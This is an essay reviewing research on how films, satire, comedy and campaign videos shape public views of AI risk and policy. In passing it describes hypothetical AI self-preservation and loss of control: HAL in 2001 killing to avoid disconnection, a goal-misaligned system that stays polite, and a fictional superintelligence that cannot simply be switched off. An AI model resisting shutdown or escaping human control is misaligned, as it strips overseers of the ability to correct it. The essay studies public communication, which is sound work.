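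For *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. People who had seen more of the films, whether the robots were friendly or hostile, felt more positive about robots. The number of films accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes. Only three films, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, were clearly linked to attitudes when examined individually, and all three have likeable robots. People who had seen *The Terminator* were not clearly more hostile to robots than people who hadn't.

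That gives some support to both the familiarity and the friendly-robot explanations, but selection could still explain the whole result. Nearly half the participants were at a London event where people pay to dress up for a film without knowing its title, in this case *Blade Runner*. Riek and colleagues acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology.

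An experiment could separate the three explanations by randomly assigning people to watch a film with a friendly robot, one with a hostile robot or one with no robot at all. Compared with the film without a robot, the explanations predict different changes in attitudes:

| Explanation | After the friendly robot | After the hostile robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fans already liked technology | No change | No change |
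| Films make robots familiar | More favourable | More favourable |
| Friendly robots outweigh hostile ones | More favourable | Less favourable |

### An evening with a friendly robot

Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, tested the effect of a film about a friendly robot on 56 students. About half watched *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief who is losing his memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The others watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), in which journalists interview the inventor of a time machine. Both films are science fiction, and the students found them equally absorbing, so any later difference between the groups was probably due to the robot or the story around it.

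Students who had seen *Robot & Frank* rated their understanding of what a robot could do for elderly people one point higher on a five-point scale. This difference of about 1.2 standard deviations is one of the largest effects in this field. About 16 days later, the difference was still 0.97 points.

But they were not clearly more willing to use such a robot. The difference was 0.16 points straight after the film, and with so few students the true effect could be from about −0.3 to +0.7. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect, in which students with a clearer idea of the robot found it easier to reconcile with their principles and were therefore more willing to use it. As in the study of cartoons about self-driving cars, part of the evidence for this is correlational. Appel and colleagues also suggest that understanding a robot better may put some people off it, which would offset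 some of the benefit.

An earlier experiment by Martina Mara and Markus Appel fits the idea that stories make robots seem less strange. People who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it did.

The students rated their own understanding rather than taking a quiz. A film about a killer robot might leave viewers with an equally clear and lasting idea of a machine that engineers have no reason to expect, so the missing half of the experiment matters more for AI risk than the half we have.

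### Does the phrase "killer robots" frighten people?

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Campaigners who want to ban them call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public.

In a 2018 experiment, which they describe on the website Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects what people think of autonomous weapons. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They also asked half the sample which science fiction films and programmes they had seen, to remind them of robot stories, and then asked about the weapons. The other half answered the questions about weapons first.

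Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a clear effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder made the keenest fans even more opposed. Any influence from fiction seemed limited to people deeply immersed in it.

Fans may have disliked the weapons for reasons unrelated to films. That explains the effect of the reminder less easily, because the researchers decided who was reminded. But a result that appears only in a small part of a sample is more likely to be due to chance.

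The opposition among fans could be compatible with the Delaware survey, in which fans liked AI more, because someone can want a robot to look after her grandfather and still object to giving one a gun. Films about armed machines could encourage people to make this kind of distinction, which general questions about supporting AI may not capture.

When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical reasons. A comedian who compares an AI system to the Terminator in passing therefore probably won't change the minds of viewers who rarely watch such films. The comparison may get a laugh and hold their attention, but the comedian still has to give them a reason for concern.

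### From the Terminator to ChatGPT

People could form most of the opinions in these studies without having used a capable AI system. In a newer study, *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest who were not studying science or engineering. They interviewed half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25.

Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight thought it had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it anyway. One student said he hadn't seen *Terminator*, "and even I am influenced by it". Surveys that divide people into viewers and non-viewers would miss this kind of influence, because the non-viewers know the stories too.

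The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen. Students readily described bad futures, including robot uprisings, machine dictatorships and people sitting around with no purpose, as in *WALL-E*. Many could offer only better healthcare or a robot to wash the dishes as good futures. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and argue that people need detailed stories about good futures in order to work towards one.

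The questions may have made films more prominent, because interviewers asked about "robots and artificial intelligence" together and the word "robots" is likely to make a student think of films. The sample was also small, young and educated.

Still, the two sets of interviews differed in a plausible way. Students in 2024–25 relied less on films and more on their own experience with programs such as ChatGPT, and they talked more about false information, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some felt that using a chatbot had shown them how exaggerated the films were. Others found the films more believable because a machine could already hold a conversation.

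American surveys suggest the same. When the Delaware researchers asked people in 2020 for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 29 per cent mentioned robots and 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. In Pew's survey of February 2026, only about 8 per cent mentioned either. The two teams may have sorted the answers differently, but the drop is so large that much of it is probably real. People who have never used a chatbot may still get their idea of AI from films, and some of them will know little about AI risk.

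### Do films show the wrong danger?

Researchers have worried for years about the impression of AI that films give people. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) announced a review, written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, of why intelligent machines in Western stories are mostly hyper-aggressive figures like the Terminator. In Japanese fiction they are more often friends or tools, such as the robot cat Doraemon. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) call the public's perception of AI an important ethical issue.

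The objection matters most for loss of control, because the engineers who worry about it expect a capable system with a slightly wrong goal, not one that hates anybody. Such a system wouldn't need a body and could be polite throughout. A viewer who knows the danger only from *The Terminator* might look for anger or a metal skeleton, find neither in a helpful chatbot, and conclude there is nothing to worry about.

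None of these studies asked people to explain how AI could escape human control, so the evidence that films cause this mistake is indirect. The Budapest students overwhelmingly imagined disasters involving conscious machines and uprisings, which broadly fits the objection. But when interviewers asked how realistic science fiction was, only two of the 60 students called it highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it contained some truth that film-makers had, in one student's words, "terribly amplified".

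In the Delaware survey, only 56 of 1,936 people first thought of AI taking over or ending the world. Regular science fiction viewers were no more likely than others to mention any kind of danger.

These results suggest that people borrow their images of an AI disaster from films without really believing them. That is better than believing them, but it doesn't give people a more accurate idea of AI risk. For example, a student who thinks *The Matrix* contains some truth may not know which part is true.

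Vivid stories can also distort which risks people discuss. One specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but warned that this doesn't mean superintelligence is the greatest risk.

Some films are also more misleading than others. The computer in *WarGames* has no malice but can't tell a game from a real war, which is much closer to the danger engineers worry about than the Terminator is.

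### "A fantasy world"

People may also stop listening to a real warning because they recognise it from a film. This resembles message discounting, except that they dismiss the warning as a story rather than a joke. In *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a focus-group study about AI in medicine, one participant recalled first encountering AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, which made it seem like "a fantasy world".

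In experiments by David Rapp and colleagues, summarised by Appel and colleagues, people read stories that contained information about the real world. They later used some of this information to answer factual questions, but they used less of it when the story had a fantastical setting than when it had an ordinary one. A story that warns about AI may therefore influence readers less if it is set on a spaceship, but still influence them somewhat.

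The Budapest students mostly placed their dark futures 100 to 200 years away, which would make them easy to accept and ignore. A few found the films so gloomy that they became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots, but they did not test this interpretation. In a parallel case, some viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* came to think of the danger from climate change as further off.

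Two experiments count against a strong version of the objection that people dismiss warnings that echo science fiction. Young and Carpenter found that the phrase "killer robots" did not reduce opposition to autonomous weapons.

The other experiment, by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), showed people a short text that presented AI as either progress or a danger, along with pictures of either helpful robots or hostile machines from films, including Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator*. According to Brewer and colleagues, support for AI was lowest among people who read about the danger and saw the hostile machines. This suggests that Skynet didn't make the warning look silly, because if it had, people who read the same warning next to a friendly robot should have been more worried.

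Both experiments measured support for a technology, which is only a rough guide to whether people took a warning seriously. In a more direct test, everyone would read the same short explanation of how people could lose control of AI. Some would also read a sentence comparing this scenario to *The Terminator*, and others a sentence explaining why it is different. Researchers could then ask how likely the danger seemed, how soon it might come and what would cause it.

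### "Like the Matrix!"

One of the Budapest students, asked to describe a bad future with AI, answered, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used film titles as shorthand in this way, expecting the interviewer to understand. The main reply to the objection that fiction misleads people is that it gives them this shorthand. Loss of control is abstract and unfamiliar, and a film gives people who have never read about it a way to start talking.

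Research on genetics supports the idea that people can use fiction to discuss a science without mistaking it for fact. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* describes studies in which audiences used films and other fiction critically, as material for discussion. In one of them, students "found facts in fictions and fictions in facts". But people probably try to sound discerning when a researcher is listening, and they may be less careful at home.

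A shared reference is especially useful to a comedian with ten seconds for a joke. But a listener who hears "Like the Matrix!" learns only that something terrible happens, not how the machines got out of control. Two people could agree with the comparison while imagining quite different dangers.

The computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* would be a more accurate reference than the Terminator, because it kills to avoid being disconnected and not out of hatred. But in the Delaware survey, 10 people named *2001* or its computer when they thought of AI, while 35 named *The Terminator* or Skynet. A writer who wants to use a machine the audience already knows will probably have to start with the Terminator, then explain that a real system could do serious damage without being angry at anyone.

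## Have campaigners reached new people with films, videos and parodies?

Some films and videos by campaigners have had millions of views, though not necessarily from people who were new to the subject. Campaigners make them because they want people to hear an explanation of AI, whereas a Hollywood writer can cut the explanation if it slows the story down.

### A product launch for killer drones

*Slaughterbots* (2017) begins like a technology company's product launch. A cheerful executive shows off a palm-sized drone, which does some tricks and then blasts a hole in a mannequin's skull. Swarms of the drones later hunt down politicians and students. The film is about the misuse of AI, because the drones do what their owners want.

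The idea for the seven-minute film came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He told Crowder (2017), of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he and his colleagues had been "failing to communicate" the risks of autonomous weapons to the public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, commissioned the film from the director Stewart Sugg. The institute wanted a global ban, and it showed the film in Geneva during a United Nations meeting of government experts on such weapons, according to Common Dreams (2017).

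*Slaughterbots* had more than 2 million views by late December, according to *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an article from CNAS, a Washington think tank. The critic thought the film worked very well as propaganda but failed miserably as an argument for a ban. The Future of Life Institute later claimed more than 70 million views for the film in *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), a press release for the next film.

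The larger figure comes from the film's makers, and most of those views must come from outside their YouTube channel. The channel had about 17 million views in total in September 2025, according to a comment by the video-maker Michael Trazzi under Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), a forum post about the cost of AI videos. The rest may come from copies on other channels and social networks.

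### A superintelligent villain for next season

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute held a contest for creative work about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms even the most expert people at a very wide range of tasks. In its brief, *Superintelligence Imagined*, the institute said it hoped entries would reach people "who have not yet been exposed to these ideas". It reports that it received more than 180 entries and that six winners shared $70,000.

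The grand prize went to Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*, about television writers who have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season. A newcomer to the team helps them work out how it would behave. This lets the characters raise objections that a viewer might have, such as why nobody just switches the machine off, and argue about the answers. The film therefore explains loss of control, which the recaps of the big comedies of 2025 and 2026 did not. It also has jokes, which Shepherd discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"* (2024).

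*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film, had about 507,000 views by September 2025. If the average viewer watched a third of it, as a commenter on the forum guessed, the total viewing time was equivalent to about 169,000 full viewings. That is a large audience for a short film on YouTube, but about 3 per cent of the audience for a good night of *Saturday Night Live*.

The judges scored entries on how well they conveyed the risks, how accurate they were and how easily they could spread. The brief advised artists to test a prototype on their intended audience but didn't require it. Shepherd has since made a second short film for people who know fairly little about AI, and has asked its fans to show it to such people and report their reactions. Those reports may help her write the next script, but she can't tell from them how many newcomers would have found the film themselves, because these viewers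 watched it at a friend's request.

### Parodies for people who know the original

Parody websites depend even more on what the visitor already knows. Open Asteroid Impact is an invented company that plans to mine asteroids by crashing them into the Earth, and promises to do it safely. Replacement.AI is an invented start-up that aims to make humans unnecessary. The Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers is an invented institute that will coordinate all the real institutes trying to make AI share human values.

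Anyone worried about losing a job can understand Replacement.AI. The asteroid parody is harder to understand because it relies on an argument AI companies have made, that dangerous technology is coming anyway and a careful company had better build it first. A visitor who has never heard this argument will see only a silly mining company. To enjoy the third parody, a visitor has to know what alignment means and that many alignment organisations exist, so it suits only people who work in the field and their friends.

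Visitors also often reach a parody site through a link from someone who already understands the joke. The parodies may still be useful for cheering up campaigners or embarrassing executives, but only one of the three, Replacement.AI, seems well suited to people new to the subject.

### Two thousand emails

Other campaigners publish regularly on YouTube. Siliconversations makes comic videos explaining AI risk, which had about 2 million views by September 2025. Rational Animations tells stories with much more elaborate animation and has spent about $4.4 million.

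In one video, Siliconversations urged viewers to email their political representatives. Trazzi spoke to people at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation, and reports that about 80,000 views led to 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. ControlAI's video with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel, led to fewer emails. Trazzi attributes this to Siliconversations spending the whole video asking for emails, while other creators talk about AI in general and leave a link under the video.

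These viewers did more than state an intention, but Trazzi got the numbers from campaigners, and regular viewers who were already convinced could have sent most of the emails. The two videos also differed in length, style and audience, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that comedy works better than drama.

### What is a minute of viewing worth?

Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch tried to calculate which of these channels gave donors the most for their money. Chen helps to run Manifund, a platform that has funded some of the videos, so he is not a neutral judge. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, multiply the minutes people spend watching by three weights:

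quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience weight is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for someone with more influence or talent. Fidelity is how well a minute of video conveys an important message, compared with a minute of video by Robert Miles, a YouTuber who had been explaining AI safety for about ten years. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how much the rater likes the message. Chen and Abramovitch then divide by the cost, including a fair wage for unpaid work.

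They estimated that people had watched Miles for 31.6 million minutes and that his videos had cost $1 million, at $100,000 a year. They gave his audience a weight of 12. His fidelity is 1 by definition, and if his alignment is also 1, the result is

31.6 million × 12 × 1 × 1 ÷ $1 million = 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar

Miles replied on the forum that he had received only about $300,000 in grants. He also counted about 144 million minutes of viewing, most of it on Computerphile, a larger channel he had made videos for. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up. The table shows the calculation with different inputs.

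| Inputs | Minutes watched | Cost | Audience weight | Result per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Abramovitch's estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 12 | 379 |
| The audience weight they gave Rational Animations | 31.6 million | $1 million | 4 | 126 |
| An average audience | 31.6 million | $1 million | 1 | 32 |
| Miles's viewing figures | 143.7 million | $1 million | 12 | 1,724 |
| Miles's viewing and grant figures | 143.7 million | $0.3 million | 12 | 5,748 |

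The highest result for the same set of his videos is about 180 times the lowest. Other creators had corrections too. Trazzi said people had watched his TikTok clips for about 4.2 million minutes, roughly ten times the estimate. Chen and Abramovitch presented their work as a first attempt, published the spreadsheet and invited people to change the weights, which is how people found these problems.

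The weight of 12 came partly from asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. But four of the 50 already worked in the field, and Abramovitch met the others mostly at gatherings in San Francisco, where AI is a common topic. He said he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami.

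Weighting viewers this way makes sense for recruiting researchers, but it is nearly the opposite of what a campaigner needs to inform the public. A truck driver like Ron Theusch would count for less than a student who would probably have heard about AI risk anyway. If every viewer counts equally, Miles's videos produced 32 minutes of viewing per dollar. Chen and Abramovitch estimate about 8 minutes per dollar for a Super Bowl advertisement, excluding production costs. The advertisement may still be better value for reaching newcomers, because its 120 million viewers came to watch football.

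### How many of the viewers were new?

Chen and Abramovitch did not measure whether they had reached new people. A commenter asked how much of the viewing was "preaching to the converted" and suggested a rough test. If a channel usually gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, a researcher could count the extra 90,000 as new people. These viewers would be new to the channel, but some might have come from another channel about AI.

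Abramovitch replied that people often need one to three years of contact with such ideas before they change careers, so repeated viewing is valuable. His critics thought the first minute someone hears about AI risk matters far more than the hundredth. One of them would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour. Abramovitch would choose the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it, because he knew of nobody who had acted on a one-minute clip. The two sides partly had different goals in mind. A two-minute video might be enough to tell someone that AI executives are frightened, but it probably wouldn't persuade her to become an engineer.

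Trazzi's figures also give an idea of how many people watch a clip in a feed to the end. His most popular TikTok video, a serious excerpt, had 1.4 million views. According to TikTok's data, either 10 or 15.5 per cent of viewers finished it, depending on the measure, and about 11,000 people started following his account. This makes the earlier assumption that one viewer in ten would finish a comedy clip look reasonable. Nobody asked the video's viewers what they had known about AI risk beforehand.

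### Do serious warnings change minds?

Campaigners have also tested their messages, mostly with serious material. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns the public about human extinction, began by testing news items and videos in 2023. It calculates a conversion rate, the share of people who change their minds about whether AI threatens humanity's existence after seeing an item. A CNN segment featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking seemed to work especially well.

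The group's founder gave later totals in a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. He estimated that the group's work had converted about 1.8 million people, at an average rate of 22 per cent, counting only changes that persisted. That implies an audience of about 8.2 million. He based his audience figures mainly on newspaper circulation and admitted that they might be too high. The conversion rate also came from people who had been asked to look at an item, but he applied it to people who may not have looked.

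For her honours thesis, Tabi Ward tested whether short stories about AI dangers raise more concern when they describe one victim than when they give statistics about many. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about a danger such as deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. Concern rose after both kinds of story, but ended up 0.06 points higher after those about one person.

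The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and the true figure could be close to zero. Ward's analysis suggests that stories about one person worked better because readers found them more vivid, though a caption in the published summary says the opposite, apparently by mistake. All the participants read a story about AI, so part of the rise in concern could come from answering the same questions twice. The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one that didn't come from a real news report, which is encouraging for fiction writers.

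Ordinary articles can have larger effects. In May 2024, American researchers gave 877 adults a made-up news article of about 400 words on the dangers of AI, and 829 others a similar article on its benefits. A control group of 1,330 read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, support for developing AI was 0.67 points lower after the article on dangers than in the control group, and 0.24 points higher after the article on benefits. The article on dangers raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points, and the article on benefits had no clear effect on it.

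Like *The Day After*, the article changed how people felt about the technology more than what they wanted the government to do. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not exclude anyone in the control group, so the effects on ordinary readers are probably smaller. People also answered immediately. And the article was about surveillance, education, health care and other everyday matters, so the results are little evidence of how people would react to a warning of extinction.

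### Should campaigners talk about extinction at all?

Some campaigners think they shouldn't talk about AI catastrophe, at least to the general public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast technology can improve, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike any in their own lives. They tested this argument on 1,063 Americans in October 2025.

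The test included 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Extinction came last overall, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The ranking can help a campaigner choose a single slogan. But every set has one winner and one loser, so the scores average zero and some theme has to come last, even if all 18 messages are persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that warnings about extinction don't work.

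With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also sharply lower a theme's score. The mental health theme did poorly mainly because of the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme scored about zero. Ward's results favour small personal stories like that line, but evidently they can fail too. Participants also chose the messages they found compelling without having to act on them.

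Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after famous scientists signed warnings in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when reports appeared about teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. These figures predate the 2026 calls for a slowdown, which most Americans said they had followed, so people may now be more receptive to warnings about extinction.

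Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in experiments with news headlines in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments included 10,800 people, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. People who read apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to present dangers and consistently cared more about bias, false information and lost jobs than about the end of the world.

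This is strong evidence against the objection when it is applied to individual people. A comedian who jokes about extinction probably won't make her audience forget about dangerous chatbots. But the people in the experiments could worry about as many things as they liked, whereas a half-hour programme has limited time and a parliament can pass only so many laws. To show that extinction crowds out other subjects in broadcasting or lawmaking, critics would need to count broadcasts and bills, because a survey about headlines doesn't measure either.

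## Can a show matter to people who never watch it?

One of the Budapest students had never seen *The Terminator*, yet said it had influenced him. A show can reach people who never chose to watch it in at least three ways. Journalists may report on it, viewers may talk about it, and someone in power may watch it and then change a policy. Audience selection matters less for these effects than for viewing, because people who dislike a comedian can still hear about the show from a colleague or be affected by a new law.

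### Hearing about it second-hand

Entertainment can lead journalists to cover a subject. *Political fact or political fiction?* (Boukes, Aalbers and Andersen, 2022) cites research that found more news about the Holocaust after *Schindler's List* (1993). Journalists also summarise the shows. A Russian website summarised The Guardian's account of the *South Park* episode about power cuts, so its readers could learn the plot without watching the episode.

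But people who avoid the news will also miss most news about comedy. Those who do see it get mostly the punchlines.

People who don't follow the news can still hear about a show in conversation. In the 1950s the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld argued that ideas often travel in two steps, from the media to people who pay attention, and then from them to people who don't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two million people watch a segment about AI and one in ten of them mentions it to two people who missed it, so 400,000 people hear about it second-hand. If three in ten of those people are new to the subject, as in the general public, conversation reaches 120,000 newcomers. If one in ten of the segment's viewers is new to the subject, the segment itself reaches 200,000.

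The real number is probably lower, since people who follow politics tend to have friends who do too. Teachers may be better placed to reach newcomers, because pupils in a class, like viewers under the old television schedule, can't switch to something else. *A Decade of The Last Week Tonight with John Oliver* (Pipaleshwar, 2025) quotes a fan who recommends recording the programme and showing it to a school or college class.

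### Two Dutch programmes about a trade agreement

The best evidence that satire can affect what a whole country pays attention to comes from the Netherlands. The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) was a proposed agreement between the European Union and the United States. Critics particularly disliked a plan to let foreign investors sue governments before special tribunals. This subject is about as hard to make funny as AI alignment, but the satirist Arjen Lubach devoted two episodes of his show *Zondag met Lubach* ("Sunday with Lubach") to TTIP.

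*Agenda-Setting With Satire* (Boukes, 2019) tested whether the episodes made more people see TTIP as an important issue. This effect, called agenda-setting, differs from persuasion because someone can decide that a treaty matters without deciding whether to support it.

In the first of three studies, Boukes surveyed the same people twice and found that those who watched the show learned more about TTIP. In the second, a randomised experiment, people who saw the show felt that they understood TTIP better, though they may not have actually understood it better. This feeling seemed to make the issue more important to them. Satire may not always have that effect, since ABC News did more than John Oliver to make net neutrality seem important in Becker and Bode's experiment.

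The third study followed attention to TTIP over time instead of questioning viewers, so it could also detect an effect on people who had only heard about the show. The episodes seemed to raise public attention briefly and politicians' attention for longer. Boukes also looked for an effect on the news media, but his summary of the findings doesn't list one.

To credit a programme with such a rise, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. In their later study of *Borgen*, a Danish television drama about a female prime minister, Boukes and two colleagues predicted each week's attention to a subject from attention in earlier weeks. They then tested whether the broadcast explained any of the difference between predicted and actual attention.

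They also assumed, as in the TTIP study, that a short-lived effect shrinks to a third every week. If an episode raised attention by 78 points in the first week, the effect would be 26 points in the second and about 9 in the third. The researchers would be unlikely to mistake another event's effect for the programme's unless that event happened in the same week and interest in it faded at a similar speed.

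This method is better at detecting a short burst of interest than a slow change, so it gives more convincing evidence of an effect on the public than on politicians. Dutch politicians had plenty of other reasons to discuss TTIP. In August 2015, MPs from across the political spectrum demanded to know why the European Commission had stopped sending them details of the negotiations, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch MPs criticise US trade treaty secrecy, want TTIP openness* (2015). The Transnational Institute, which opposed such agreements, says in TNI's *Zondag met Lubach* that it and other groups had also published a newspaper article on the subject a few days before one of Lubach's programmes.

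A student thesis, *Just joking?*, examined how Lubach's show influenced the Dutch parliament more generally. It found an effect when an item was highly polarised or when a party was closely identified with the issue, and the opposite effect when the show criticised a party. If American politicians respond similarly, they may be slow to take up jokes about AI risk, because neither party is closely identified with the issue.

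### Thirty episodes of *Borgen*

Boukes and colleagues studied all 30 episodes of *Borgen*, broadcast between 2010 and 2013. This avoided a possible problem with the TTIP episodes, which may have been chosen for study because they seemed influential. Each *Borgen* episode drew about 1.5 million viewers, or 27 per cent of the Danish population. The researchers identified each episode's main subject, such as immigration or piracy, and collected Google searches for it and articles about it in five national newspapers, from six months before the broadcast to six months after.

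Only four episodes were followed by a rise in searches, and three were followed by a fall. Newspaper coverage rose after two and fell after one. The researchers ran about 120 statistical tests and found ten significant results, when chance alone would produce about six. They doubt the apparently permanent effects, partly because the data were noisy. The rise in searches about immigration, for instance, began about four weeks after the episode, when newspapers were also writing more about the subject.

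When *Borgen* dealt with gender equality, searches clearly jumped, by about 78 points on a scale where 100 is the busiest week of the year, but they quickly fell back.

Newspaper coverage had a more consistent effect, predicting searches for 12 of the 30 subjects. The researchers adjusted for this coverage when they estimated the effect of *Borgen* on searches. This keeps them from attributing to the drama searches that the news prompted, but if an episode led to news stories that made people curious, the adjustment would also hide part of the episode's indirect effect.

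The episode about prostitution was thought to be influential. Mai Henriksen, a Conservative politician, called for prostitution to be legalised and later said that it had been smart to use *Borgen* "as a lever to get a debate started". Yet neither searches nor newspaper coverage rose detectably.

Boukes and colleagues suggest that *Borgen* had little effect partly because it moved to a new subject almost every week. Lubach, by contrast, spent whole segments on one treaty. A long segment explaining one AI danger may therefore attract more attention than jokes about AI scattered over a season.

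The effect of the September 2026 jokes would be hard to measure this way. Jordan Klepper mocked the agreement between Trump and the AI companies the day after they signed it, so a rise in searches that week could easily be due to the agreement itself.

### John Oliver and the 45,000 comments

Oliver's segment on net neutrality is the most famous example of a comedian influencing a regulator. On 1 June 2014 he spent 13 minutes attacking a proposal by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). He finished by asking internet trolls to "focus your indiscriminate rage in a useful direction" and write to the commission. The next day its comment system struggled with heavy traffic.

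By 4 June the FCC had received more than 45,000 comments on the proposal, according to GBH's *John Oliver helps rally 45,000 net neutrality comments to FCC* (2014). But the count began on 15 May, more than two weeks before Oliver's segment, so some of these people commented before it aired. AlterNet's *John Oliver's hilarious net neutrality plea crashes FCC website* (2014) reported that the commission said it was "unclear" whether the traffic was directly related to him.

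About a million people watched the programme on HBO, and the clip had nearly 780,000 YouTube views by the Tuesday afternoon, according to Wilstein in *John Oliver's Net Neutrality Clip Broke the FCC Website*. Even if viewers wrote all 45,000 comments, that is only about one comment for every 40 viewings. Siliconversations' comic videos produced emails at the same rate.

Oliver certainly prompted some of the comments, because their writers said so. One of them, quoted in MuckRock's *"I with John Oliver"*, wrote that Oliver "has a British accent so i believed him". This person may have been joking, but if not, Oliver moved them to act without teaching them much. Staff at the regulator, the FCC, also discussed the segment in emails that journalists later obtained, according to Engadget's *Here's what the FCC thought about John Oliver's net neutrality rant* (2014).

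Oliver's share of the hundreds of thousands of comments that followed is much less certain. Pew Research Center compared the comments with templates from two campaign websites and found that 45 per cent of those submitted in the final week came from the templates. The people who sent them may have been responding to the campaigns, but the two causes are difficult to separate because one campaign, Battle for the Net, featured Oliver's segment on its home page. Visitors could see the joke there without watching his show.

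In February 2015 the FCC adopted strong net neutrality rules. Oliver had helped publicize the issue, but campaigners and technology companies had lobbied for such rules, and President Obama had publicly called for them in November 2014. The comments don't show that the commission would have decided differently without the segment.

The decision still shows why this route could matter to people who know little, because the rules covered customers who had never heard of net neutrality. Compulsory testing of AI systems could likewise protect people who have never heard of AI risk, though it would not make them any better informed.

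### Three films at Camp David

Three well-known stories are about presidents who watched a film at Camp David, their country retreat, and later signed something.

According to *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* in June 1983, the weekend it opened. At a meeting a few days later, he described the plot, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

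This is the strongest of the three stories because it includes a specific question and an official answer. Reagan knew little about computers and watched the film for entertainment, so he counts as an uninformed viewer, though he was also the president. But government specialists had known about the weakness since the 1960s, and the screenwriters had consulted one of them, Willis Ware. The film brought Ware's warning to the president, but it didn't uncover the problem, and the directive might have come eventually without it. Reagan's question was about the break-in, not the part of the film closest to loss of control, in which a computer mistakes a game for a war.

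On 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before *The Day After* was broadcast, Reagan wrote in his diary that the film was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed". People sometimes credit the film with the treaty he signed in 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range nuclear missiles.

The diary supports the first half of this story better than the second. Reagan's own reaction, in the same entry, was that America must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war, which is roughly what his secretary of state told viewers after the broadcast. He had said before seeing the film that he wanted to make nuclear weapons obsolete. A treaty would also have been much harder to reach before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The film may have strengthened a feeling Reagan already had, but his diary entry is not evidence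 that it changed his policy.

When Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, Josh Boak and Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

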